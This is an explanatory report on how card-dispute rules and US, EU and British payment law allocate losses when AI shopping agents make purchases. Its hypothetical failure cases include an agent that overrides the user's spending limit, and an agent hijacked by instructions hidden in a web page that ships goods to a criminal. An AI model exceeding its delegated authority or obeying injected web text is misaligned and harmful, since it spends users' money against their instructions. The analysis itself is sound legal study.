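# Dispute and liability rules for purchases made by AI agents

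## How a card dispute works and where a buying agent fits

A shopping agent is AI software that finds goods and pays for them on a user's behalf. The company that supplies it is called the agent provider. Since April 2025 the large card networks and several technology firms have launched schemes for such payments, and in the autumn of 2026 personal assistants such as Meta's Muse began buying things for cardholders, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. When a purchase goes wrong, dispute and liability rules determine what counts as proof of the user's instructions, who bears the loss, and where the user can complain.

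Most of the schemes send the payment over the card networks, so they use a dispute procedure that banks designed for people who press the "buy" button themselves. Agents still make few card purchases, but the system that handles disputes over them is very large. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025* projects 286 million chargebacks worldwide for 2026.

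### A 120-dollar order, from complaint to arbitration

An ordinary card payment has five parties. The cardholder buys from the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that collects card payments for the merchant. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the issuer and the acquirer.

When a cardholder pays 120 dollars for running shoes at an online shop, the shop's acquirer sends a request for approval to the network, which passes it to the issuer. The issuer's approval travels back the same way (Mastercard, *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide*, 2023). The acquirer usually submits the purchase within a day for clearing, the step that puts the charge on the cardholder's statement.

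If something is wrong with the order, the cardholder complains to her card issuer. Only the issuer can start a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under network rules. It may ask her for a detailed explanation before it decides whether it has a right to dispute the payment. If it goes ahead, it temporarily credits her account while it pulls the money back from the merchant, according to CardPaymentOptions' *How to fight chargebacks*. Statute partly determines how far the issuer must grant this provisional credit and when it may take it back.

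The issuer also has to pick a reason code, the category under which the network lets it file. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024) calls these codes dispute conditions and sorts them into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Mastercard's four groups are nearly the same. Each code has its own minimum requirements, deadline and paperwork. Visa's deadline is usually 120 days, though Chargeflow, a firm that sells chargeback services, notes that both the limit and its starting date vary with the condition. A complaint that matches no code cannot become a chargeback, even if it is reasonable. If a bank loses money because someone broke a network rule, it can file a compliance case instead, but cardholders cannot.

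Once the issuer files, Mastercard automatically credits it and debits the acquirer. The acquirer then takes the 120 dollars from the merchant's account, or covers the loss itself if the account is empty. The merchant can accept this or answer with evidence that the payment should stand, such as signed proof of delivery to the cardholder's billing address. This answer is called the representment (Mastercard's term is "second presentment"). When the acquirer submits it, the acquirer gets its 120 dollars back and the issuer bears the loss.

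The issuer may accept the rebuttal or continue the dispute. For Mastercard disputes, Elavon, an acquirer, gives itself 45 days to submit the rebuttal. The issuer then has 45 days to open "pre-arbitration", a last exchange of arguments between the two banks. The acquirer must reply within 30 days or take the loss. If it rejects the issuer's case, the issuer has 10 days to escalate to arbitration, where Mastercard's own dispute staff decide the case from the written submissions. Together, these steps can take 130 days before arbitration starts. The losing bank then has 45 days to appeal.

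Hardly anyone would take a dispute over a pair of shoes to arbitration. Visa's *Merchant dispute resolution best practices* warns merchants that losing an arbitration may bring filing and review fees, and Chargeflow puts Visa's ruling fee at 600 dollars since April 2025. If that figure is right, the fee is five times the price of the order. Small disputes therefore probably end at the chargeback or the representment, so the evidence a merchant can produce quickly matters a great deal. The cardholder has little part in the process after her first complaint. The procedure divides a loss between two banks, and her issuer can stop pursuing the dispute at any stage.

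### The two grounds of dispute

Leaving aside duplicate charges, wrong amounts and similar slips in processing, a cardholder has two grounds for complaint.

One claim a cardholder can make is "I did not authorise this". An unauthorised payment is roughly one made by someone without the account holder's authority, though the exact definition depends on the applicable law or rule. For online orders, Visa's condition 10.4 covers the claim that the cardholder neither authorised nor took part in the transaction. She normally pays little or nothing, because United States law caps her share of the loss and the networks' "zero liability" rules usually remove the rest. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer reimburses her and then recovers the money from the merchant through the acquirer, unless the merchant can show proper authorisation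 and authentication.

Strong authentication can shift the loss from a fraudulent purchase from the merchant to the card issuer. The standard online card check is 3-D Secure, which many shoppers know as a code by text message or a prompt in a banking app. During checkout, the issuer receives data about the purchase and the device, then either lets the payment proceed without involving the shopper (the "frictionless" flow) or asks her to prove who she is. Under Visa Secure, Visa's version, a merchant is protected from fraud-related disputes if the customer passes the check, or if the merchant attempted it but the issuer or cardholder did not participate. In both cases, an issuer that has refunded its customer cannot charge the payment back to the merchant, so it bears the loss. A merchant who never attempted the check can still take the payment but has no such protection. Visa says the rules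 vary by region.

The other ground for a dispute is that the cardholder did not get what they were promised. Visa's consumer conditions include goods that never arrived, goods that were defective or not as described, counterfeits and misrepresentation. The merchant normally pays in these disputes. Authentication does not protect it, because proof that the cardholder ordered the shoes does not show that they arrived.

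A dispute on this second ground depends on whether the goods match what the merchant promised, not on whether they suit the buyer. Someone who orders size 42 and receives size 42 as the shop described it, but needed size 43, has no dispute on this ground and has to rely on the shop's returns policy. Visa lets the merchant set that policy, provided that the merchant discloses it properly before the purchase. This rule is sensible for a human buyer, and few people would expect their bank to refund them for choosing the wrong size, but it seems much less reasonable when software made the choice.

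### What changes when software places the order

The chargeback procedure has no role for the shopping agent or its provider. Money moves between issuer and acquirer, and no step debits the agent provider, even if the agent's mistake caused the whole dispute. A bank or merchant that wants its money back from the provider needs a contract or a lawsuit. Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud, how the merchant, issuer and agent platform should divide the loss remains largely unresolved.

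Much depends on whether the user is present at the moment of payment. In a human-present purchase the user approves the final cart, while in a human-not-present purchase the user only sets limits in advance and leaves the buying to the agent. The chair of the agentic payments task force at EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications behind card payments, cites human-not-present purchases as a case where the assumptions of traditional commerce do not necessarily apply.

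The first difficulty is classifying the transaction. Card networks distinguish between cardholder-initiated transactions, in which the cardholder takes part and authenticates at the time, and merchant-initiated ones, such as monthly subscription charges, in which the merchant later charges a stored card with permission given earlier. Each later charge carries a reference linking it to the first, authenticated payment. Mastercard calls this reference a Trace ID, and Visa calls it an Original Transaction Identifier.

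A 2026 analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons explains why an agent's purchase fits neither the cardholder-initiated nor the merchant-initiated category. For example, a user might tell an agent to buy some running shoes when the price drops to 120 dollars, which happens two weeks later. The user isn't there to authenticate the payment, so it does not behave like a cardholder-initiated one. But the merchant did not initiate it either, and because the agent picked the shop, the user may never have bought anything there, in which case there is no first payment to refer back to. Visa's public rulebook has had express provisions on agent transactions since April 2026, while FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public processing rules at that date.

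3-D Secure was also built for human shoppers. An issuer's server can check up to 150 data elements, including the device, its location and how the shopper types. An agent running in a data centre has a suspicious internet address and no typing rhythm, so the server issues the challenge. The agent cannot receive the text message or provide a fingerprint, and the payment times out. A user who is present can presumably answer the challenge, so the failure mostly affects unattended purchases.

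FBT Gibbons describes two workarounds. The first lets a merchant or platform request authentication without the cardholder in session if the request links back to an earlier authenticated mandate. The second is an exemption that the industry created for corporate purchasing. Neither was made for consumers' shopping agents. Under the Visa Secure rules above, a merchant that skips the check altogether to let agents through would take back the fraud risk. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants without a reliable proof of authorisation to block agents instead. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, but fraud liability may not have been the reason, because merchants also worry about losing sight of how their customers shop.

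On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework that mainly proposes "Intent Services", through which the parties to a payment could register and look up what the consumer authorised. The framework may eventually lead to changes in 3-D Secure and to a marker identifying agent transactions. It is still under consultation, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that no participant has to adopt it.

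Nearly all the card schemes use payment tokens, which are substitutes for the card number. The merchant or agent holds the token, and the card system matches it to the real card when a payment comes in, much as with Apple Pay. A token can also be limited to one agent, one merchant or one amount, so a thief who copies it can do little with it elsewhere. The "agentic tokens" from Visa and Mastercard come with further data, Mint reports, including what the consumer wants, the spending limit and whether the agent is trusted. Some users instead give the agent their card number, a practice that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking. Stripe's Link wallet sometimes gives the agent a one-time virtual card, which some merchants find makes returns harder to process.

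A token with a 150-dollar limit can stop a 200-dollar payment, but it cannot show whether the agent bought the shoes the user wanted. Checking that requires a mandate, a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy or pay, and the issuer must be able to read it. The mandate usually has a cryptographic signature, which exposes later tampering. Issuers' access to this information was still a concern at a banking conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes banks that may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

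### Five ways the purchase can fail

The same 120-dollar shoes can go wrong in quite different ways:

- In an approved error, the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the final cart. The user asked for trail shoes, the agent offers road shoes, and the user taps "confirm" without noticing.
- In a limit breach, the agent acts alone and violates an instruction the user set. The user's limit was 100 dollars and the agent paid 120.
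- In an error within limits, the purchase satisfies every recorded instruction and is still not what the user wanted. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, imagine a shopper who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen.
- With a hijacked agent or account, a criminal takes control of the login or alters the agent's instructions, for instance through text hidden in a web page, and the shoes go to the criminal's address.
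- In merchant non-delivery, the agent orders correctly and pays a shop that never sends anything. Payment executives told Mint that agents have already bought from fake online stores of this sort.

Non-delivery fits the "not what I was promised" ground, and a hijacking looks most like an ordinary unauthorised payment. The other three are harder to classify, because the user did let the agent shop and the merchant may have supplied exactly what the agent ordered. Some bank executives told Mint that their banks plan to treat a customer's authorisation of an agent like lending a card to a relative or friend. On that view, even the limit breach starts to look like an authorised payment, and the user would have to settle it with the agent, as they would with a friend who overspent. That seems harsh when the user wrote down a limit and the agent ignored it, and it is one reason a readable mandate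 matters. On the merchant side, Suresh expects some shoppers to claim falsely that their agent "went rogue", and a merchant with no record of the instructions would struggle to contest the claim.

### Three questions for every scheme

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) raises two questions. The first is what could prove that a user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase. The second is who is accountable for a bad purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network. Both questions apply to every scheme, and the card procedure raises a third, about filing.

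How well a scheme can prove the buyer's mandate to the agent depends on who signs the record, how precise it is, and whether the issuer can see it when a complaint arrives. A record of "running shoes, under 150 dollars" can prove that the agent went outside those limits, but it can't show that the agent made a mistake within them.

A card scheme may expressly assign who bears the loss, or it may leave the existing rules to apply. In Suresh's reading, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk when the agent authenticates properly and the token is valid, but there is no new liability shift for agent purchases yet.

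To dispute a card purchase, the user needs an issuer willing to act and a reason code that fits the complaint. Even perfect proof that the agent exceeded its limits does the user little good if no code covers that. A payment outside the card system may have no issuer to complain to.

The main launches so far are these:

- April 2025: Visa announces Intelligent Commerce, its programme for letting agents pay with tokens.
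- April 2025: Mastercard announces Agent Pay, which ties tokens to particular agents; Verifiable Intent, its format for recording instructions, comes later.
- May 2025: Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launches x402 for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar.
- September 2025: Google announces AP2, with its signed mandates.
- September 2025: OpenAI and Stripe release the Agentic Commerce Protocol for checkout through an AI assistant.
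- Late 2025: Visa adds the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants recognise approved agents.
- April 2026: American Express announces Agent Purchase Protection, a promise to cover charges from agent errors that it still words in the future tense.
- 18 April 2026: Visa releases its framework for agentic payments, a date given by Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*.
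- 13 October 2026: American Express publishes Intent Intelligence, a framework for recording a customer's instructions, with no live integrations yet according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

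## United States law on unauthorised and mistaken payments

The card networks' dispute rules are private contracts that can give cardholders more protection than federal law requires, as the zero-liability policies do, but not less. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, prepaid accounts and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, while the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the first through Regulation E and the second through Regulation Z. A user's rights therefore depend on whether she gives her agent a debit card or a credit card to buy the 120-dollar running shoes.

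### Debit cards and the furnished "access device"

Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define this as a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiates without "actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

How much she can lose depends on how quickly she reports the problem. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the text of the rule as of June 2026, contains three limits:

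- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is missing, she loses 50 dollars at most.
- If she takes longer, she loses 500 dollars at most. The sum consists of up to 50 dollars for the first two days, plus whatever the thief took after that and before her call, if the bank shows that an earlier call would have prevented it.
- If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she does not report it within 60 days, she can also lose everything the thief takes after the 60 days, again if the bank shows that a report would have stopped it.

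Suppose a thief spends 80 dollars in the first two days and another 300 before the cardholder calls her bank. She owes 350 dollars, made up of 50 for the first period and 300 for the second. If the thief had spent 900 dollars in the second period, the cap would limit her total liability to 500 dollars. Zero-liability policies usually spare cardholders these losses, but they too cover only unauthorised payments, so the definition of "unauthorised" still matters.

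Several further rules favour the consumer. The bank must prove that she authorised the transfer. Carelessness does not increase her share of the loss, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. She cannot sign these rights away, and a network rule such as Visa's on cardholder responsibility for agent purchases cannot remove them. These rules help her little, though, if Regulation E treats the agent's purchase as authorised.

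To start an investigation, a customer has to report the error within 60 days of the statement, and can do so by phone. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account, according to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*. Pay Magazine (2014) gives a longer limit of 90 days for debit card purchases. The bank has to correct any error within one business day of finishing its investigation and report its findings within three.

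A bank cannot require a customer to contact the merchant before it investigates her claim. In a 2019 case, the CFPB found fault with an institution that summarily rejected claims because the customers had bought from the same merchant before. Agents will presumably often buy from shops their users have already used, so a bank might be tempted to reject claims about agents' purchases for the same reason.

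The bank must investigate every kind of error that Regulation E lists, but the loss caps apply only to unauthorised transfers. The definition of an unauthorised transfer has an exclusion that could cover most agent purchases. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if it comes from a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access" to the account, which includes a card number or a password, and probably a payment token too.

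The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, covers consumers who give a card or other access device, and authority to use it, to someone "such as a family member or co-worker". If that person "exceeds the authority given", the consumer is "fully liable for the transfers" unless the consumer had already notified the bank. The bank executives who compare an AI agent to a relative with a borrowed card closely follow this comment.

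The comment is harsh on a user whose agent exceeds its spending limit. If she gives the agent a debit card and a limit of 100 dollars, and it pays 120, she bears the full 120 dollars, with no 50-dollar cap, because she furnished the card. This holds even though nobody authorised the payment in the ordinary sense of the word. Calling the bank that evening protects her against the agent's later purchases but not those it has already made, and a faulty agent might place twenty orders before she looks at her phone.

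The user has an even weaker claim for an error within limits, because the agent did have authority. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. The claim is weaker still for an approved error, because the user agreed to that specific payment.

Lawyers disagree about how firmly this rule applies to AI. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, calls the question between the user and the bank "largely settled" and says that someone who hands credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the result. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, calls it "currently unresolved" whether giving an agent access satisfies Regulation E's authorisation requirements. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade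 group for retail banks, takes a middle position and warns of an "access device" trap that may shift the full loss to the consumer. The group's concern carries some weight because banks would save money if the exclusion applied. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to be right when an agent exceeds its limits, but it extends a comment about relatives and co-workers to software, which the comment doesn't mention.

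### Ways around the exclusion

The exclusion does not apply if someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, imagines an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether the provider fraudulently induced the consumer to hand over the card on the premise that the agent would never buy 260 of anything. Fraudulent inducement would be hard to prove here. The CFPB's examples of it are people who pose as the consumer's bank and phishing scammers, and a provider that honestly sold an unreliable product differs greatly from both.

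Lande also points out that the consumer has to show she received no benefit. A thief usually keeps the goods, whereas an agent has them sent to the consumer's home. If an agent bought shoes she didn't want, she would have to argue that they are no benefit to her, even though she could perhaps return them.

A user whose agent is hijacked has a much better case. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster obtains a consumer's account details by hacking a company she shared them with. This fits a criminal who breaks into an agent provider's systems and uses the stored card. It fits less well if the criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent places the order itself. The bank could then argue that the user had furnished the card to the agent, while the user could answer that the criminal initiated the payment and used the agent only as a tool. The user's argument seems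 closer to the purpose of the fraud exception, but none of the bureau's examples covers this situation.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer, but the official commentary suggests that this doesn't cover a payment of the right amount for the wrong item. For a purchase at a shop's payment terminal, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* has the bank verify the information sent with the transfer, for example by checking the amount against the sales receipt. If an agent ordered the wrong shoes for 120 dollars and the bank paid 120 dollars, the amounts match. The regulation's list of errors also doesn't include goods that never arrive, so a debit card user whose agent pays a fake shop has to rely mainly on the card network's chargeback rules.

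Another possible argument is that an AI agent is not a "person". The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and software is neither. If only a person can be furnished with an access device, the exclusion might not apply to a user who gave her card to software. Lawyers have raised similar questions without adopting this argument. The Consumer Bankers Association asks whether a consumer who authorises an AI agent has "provided" an access device, and Chargeflow notes that Regulation E does not say whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds.

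Even if a court accepted the point, it might not help the user, because an unauthorised transfer must itself be initiated by "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is not a person, either the user or the agent provider must have made the payment. If the user made it, using the agent as a tool much as she would use a browser, the transfer is hers. The provider is an organisation and therefore a person, but the user furnished it with the card. To win, she would need a court to treat the provider as the person who initiated the payment but not as the person who received the card, which seems difficult to defend.

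### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars, or at the amount of the unauthorised charges made before she notified the issuer, if that is less. The issuer has to prove that a charge was authorised. Regulation Z has no exclusion for furnished devices, so in one respect a credit card is safer than a debit card to give to an agent. However, its test for authorisation is broader than the one for debit cards, because a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card.

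Actual authority is the authority that the user gave the agent, and it can be express or implied. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an express instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday at up to $400 each. Implied authority lets the agent make the choices that a task requires, as when a user asks for her regular grocery order every Sunday. Apparent authority arises when the user's conduct leads a merchant reasonably to believe that the agent may buy. The user may then be bound by the purchase even if she had privately told the agent not to make it.

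In the limit breach, the agent had no actual authority to spend 120 dollars. But the merchant saw a valid card or token and an order going to the cardholder's address, and didn't know about the 100-dollar limit. Goodwin's lawyers think that apparent authority "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority, while the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether the doctrine applies to AI agents. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, whether a use was authorised depends on state or other applicable law, so the answer could differ between states.

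A mandate that the merchant can read might change this result. A merchant that receives a signed record with a $100 limit would struggle to claim that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $120. If only the agent provider receives the record, the merchant's belief remains reasonable and the user is no better off. Which parties receive the mandate may therefore affect the user's legal rights as well as the evidence.

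Courts have also looked at whether the cardholder benefited from the arrangement. In *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut appeals court decision cited by the Consumer Bankers Association, the cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his account. The court did not allow him to claim unauthorised use, even though another person may have made the charges. An issuer could make the same argument against someone who benefits from a shopping agent, although convenience is a much vaguer benefit than a monthly payment.

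### Credit card billing errors and claims against the issuer

Unlike Regulation E, Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute a charge for goods that they have "not accepted" or that the merchant did not deliver "as agreed". The CFPB's examples include the wrong goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. The right doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods that the consumer has accepted.

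The dispute procedure is generous to credit cardholders. A cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, but she need not contact the merchant first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile, she can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report her as delinquent for it. After the deadline, the issuer may not reverse a final credit on the basis of better evidence from the merchant. A debit card user, whose money has already left her account, has to wait for a provisional credit.

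This right clearly applies when an agent orders correctly and the shop sends nothing. It is less useful when the agent chose the wrong product. As in a network dispute, when the agent orders road shoes and the shop sends them, the shop has delivered as agreed, even if the user wanted trail shoes.

She could refuse the parcel and say that she never accepted it, but the CFPB's example of non-acceptance is a consumer who turned goods away "because they did not comply with the contract", and these shoes do comply. If the agent exceeded her limit, she might reply that there was no contract at 120 dollars because the agent had no power to make one, but that argument again depends on whether the agent had apparent authority.

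Goodwin's lawyers nevertheless see more room for users here than under the debit rules. They expect some cardholders to present dissatisfaction with the agent's choice as a failure of acceptance or delivery. Some users could get a refund this way, but only if the issuer accepts a doubtful description of what happened. In practice, the merchant then usually bears the loss, although it may have done nothing wrong.

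The issuer's investigation may not help the user much either. The steps that the CFPB suggests for a claim of unauthorised use include comparing the charge with the consumer's earlier purchases and checking where the goods went. A thief's order often looks odd on both counts, but an order from an agent that knows its user's habits and ships to her home would look genuine even if it broke her instructions.

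The way an agent pays can also affect a user's right to dispute undelivered goods with her card issuer. The right generally extends to purchases through a payment intermediary, but only if the intermediary charges the card for the exact amount at the time of the purchase. For example, a user might load 500 dollars from her credit card into an agent's wallet, and the agent might spend 120 dollars of it on shoes a week later. If the shoes never arrive, she cannot dispute the purchase with her card issuer. She keeps the right if the wallet instead charges her card 120 dollars when the agent places the order, though few users are likely to know which kind of wallet they have.

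Section 1026.12(c) of Regulation Z separately lets a cardholder raise claims (other than tort claims) and defences against the card issuer if a merchant fails to resolve a dispute over a credit card purchase. She must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. The purchase must exceed 50 dollars and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, though these two limits do not apply in some cases, such as when the issuer controls the merchant. She can withhold only what she still owes on the purchase when she first complains, which is nothing if she has already paid the bill.

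State law determines where an online purchase takes place. A larger obstacle for people who use agents is that they can hold the issuer responsible only for the merchant's failings. If the merchant sold what the agent ordered, the user may have no claim against it to assert against the issuer, and the section doesn't make the issuer responsible for the agent provider.

### When software makes the contract

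The federal rules mainly concern the user and her bank. Contract law determines whether she owes the shop anything, and most states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that acts on its own without a person reviewing what it does. This definition fits AI assistants well, though it was not written with them in mind.

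Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A user therefore cannot cancel an order merely because she never saw it. She can still argue that the agent exceeded its authority, which is a question of agency law.

Section 10 of UETA also has a rule for mistakes, but it protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", according to Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*. For example, a shopper might type 11 pairs instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page that gives her no chance to catch the mistake. She can avoid the order if she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the goods and has not used or benefited from them.

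This rule does not cover a user whose own agent orders 11 pairs. She made no error herself, and the software that did was her own. The case is slightly closer to the rule if she approved the error, since she tapped "confirm" herself. But she was still dealing with her own agent, and the confirmation screen gave her a chance to correct the mistake. The rule might apply if the shop supplied the shopping assistant, because the shopper would then be dealing with someone else's electronic agent.

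Section 10 leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. Clemens's *Agentic Commerce is Coming* describes a retailer that accidentally lists a product at an absurdly high price and an agent that pays it, where a human buyer would have noticed the error. The user might persuade a court to undo the sale, but she would have to sue instead of filling in a dispute form.

It is also unclear whether telling the agent something counts as telling the user. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that many laws require businesses to deliver disclosures to the consumer, without settling whether delivery to her agent is enough. For example, if only the agent saw the words "final sale" in a shop's returns policy, the shop and the user could reasonably disagree about whether she had notice of them.

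### Claims against the agent provider

When the merchant and the bank both did their jobs, the agent provider is the obvious party to blame. Goodwin's lawyers regard the provider's liability as the unsettled part of the law, and write that it is "where the real risk lives". The payment statutes do not cover it, so courts would have to apply general contract and agency principles to what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

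Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows all of the user's instructions and books a connecting flight that leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She might argue that her request implicitly required a usable ticket. The provider might argue that she could have set a minimum connection time. The error falls within the limits she set, and a mandate that records only her explicit instructions would favour the provider, because it would show that the agent followed all of them.

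The user's contract with the provider may determine the outcome before any such argument begins. At the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium, which brought together banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, participants doubted that consumers could get significant protection from terms of service they rarely read and cannot negotiate. Many online providers also require arbitration and rule out class actions. A user who loses 120 dollars then has to pursue the claim alone, and the time and fees could easily outweigh the loss.

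In theory, agency law offers users more protection. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and must generally disclose conflicts of interest and obtain the principal's consent to them. If the same duties bound a shopping agent's provider, it could not secretly steer users towards merchants that pay it commission. But it is unclear whether AI tools legally qualify as agents. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that if they do not, providers may owe no such duty and could legally put other companies' incentives ahead of the user's interests. Users would then be bound by the AI agent's purchases, as they would be by a human agent's, without being owed the same loyalty.

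Product liability also fits poorly because it covers injuries from unreasonably dangerous products, and a pair of unwanted shoes is unlikely to qualify. A user who built her own agent may have no provider to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a provider over an undisclosed commission, which could count as a deceptive practice under federal consumer protection law, but that would not necessarily get a particular user's 120 dollars refunded.

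Regulation E may also give consumers recourse against some agent providers. The CFPB treats a company as a "financial institution", with its own duty to investigate errors, if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. The bureau's guidance applies this to non-bank payment apps whose wallets make debit card payments. An agent provider with a similar wallet might also qualify, and its users could then dispute a hijacked payment with the provider as well as the bank. This would help users less when an agent exceeds their limits, because the exclusion for furnished devices would still apply.

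Evidence is a problem on all these routes. Goodwin advises providers to define the agent's authority precisely, keep a retrievable record of what the user authorised, and ask for confirmation of unusual purchases. A provider that follows this advice would prevent some disputes and hold most of the records in the rest. Goodwin recommends these measures partly to strengthen the provider's defence.

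### Proposals for reform

The CFPB has asked about a related issue but has not resolved this one. In August 2025 it requested comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative" in obtaining her financial data, and whether a representative should owe her a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put her interests first. FBT Gibbons notes that the answer will affect which AI companies can run shopping agents but will not close the gap in Regulation E. An agent authorised to read a user's account data could still buy the wrong item.

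Clemens, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants the bureau to make a more direct change by updating Regulation E and clarifying that consumers do not waive all their error-resolution rights by authorising an agent. This would deal with the worst reading of the furnished-device exclusion, but the bureau would still face the hardest part, deciding which agent mistakes count as errors and who pays for them. When he wrote, before April 2026, neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed changing the rules he considers outdated for agent purchases.

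Loyd, in *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI*, stresses that the Consumer Bankers Association's paper does not call for immediate new regulation. The association suggests private network rules that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks. But its head of policy, Kelvin Chen, told American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* that people could lose all their funds and not know how to get relief.

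Participants at the association's symposium discussed several other options:

- States could license AI providers as they license money transmitters, and require bonds to cover consumers' losses. Licences for money transmission in 49 states can cost a company upwards of 1 million dollars and take two years, which would be hard on start-ups.
- Users could have a right to dispute an agent's decision and see the data behind it, as they can with errors in a credit report. The process might be too slow for agents that buy constantly.
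- Congress could ban payments from merchants to agent providers for steering purchases, following a similar ban on kickbacks in real estate settlement.
- An industry body could certify agents, and the payment networks could refuse those without a certificate. Developers might write the standards to suit themselves.

Only the second of these would give users a new way to complain, and even that does not seem to guarantee a refund. A "distinct minority" of participants favoured legislation.

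Consumer advocates are more worried about losing existing rights. In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center (2026) answered a request for information from Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. The center asked the committee to monitor how consumer protection law applies to AI agents, and to reject industry requests for safe harbours or for federal law that overrides state protections. It argued that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI. That is a fair answer to a bank that blames its own software, but it does not solve the problem for someone who uses an agent, because Regulation E may apply in full and still treat the loss as authorised.

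These questions appear to have remained open in late 2026. Chargeflow's survey of the rules as of November found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents under Regulation Z, and describes the apparent authority test as untested for them. Several schemes rely on signed mandates, and Klungness and colleagues describe those that AP2 uses to record the user's consent as also untested before courts and regulators.

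## European and British law on payment consent and refunds

The main European payment statute is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015). EU member states turned it into national law, and Britain largely kept it after leaving the EU. Under PSD2, a refund from the bank depends mainly on whether the payer consented to the payment. European payment law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for furnished cards, under which a user who gives her agent a debit card usually bears the loss when the agent overspends.

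### Consent to a payment

Article 64 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. She can consent to one payment or a series, in whatever form she has agreed with her payment service provider, which for a card payment is the issuer. If she tells the issuer that she did not consent, Article 73 requires it to refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects fraud and reports its grounds to the national authority. Under Article 71, she must complain promptly after noticing the payment, and within 13 months at the latest. The comparable American deadlines are 60 days from the statement.

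Under Article 74, a user can lose up to 50 euros if someone else used her lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and the whole amount if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Users who paste a card number and banking password into an agent could be found grossly negligent, since Article 69 obliges them to take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. A payment token made for the agent mostly avoids this problem, because the user never shares those credentials.

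European and British law seems to protect a user whose agent exceeds her spending limit better than American debit card law does. If she set a limit of 100 euros and the agent paid 120, she never agreed to that payment, so on a plain reading it is unauthorised and the issuer owes her a refund. But the issuer could reply that Article 64 refers to the form of consent she and the issuer agreed on. If her card terms treat every payment with the agent's token as consent, she consented in the agreed form, and the 100-euro limit was a matter between her and the agent provider. That reply would be much weaker if the limit was built into the token or into a mandate that the issuer had received.

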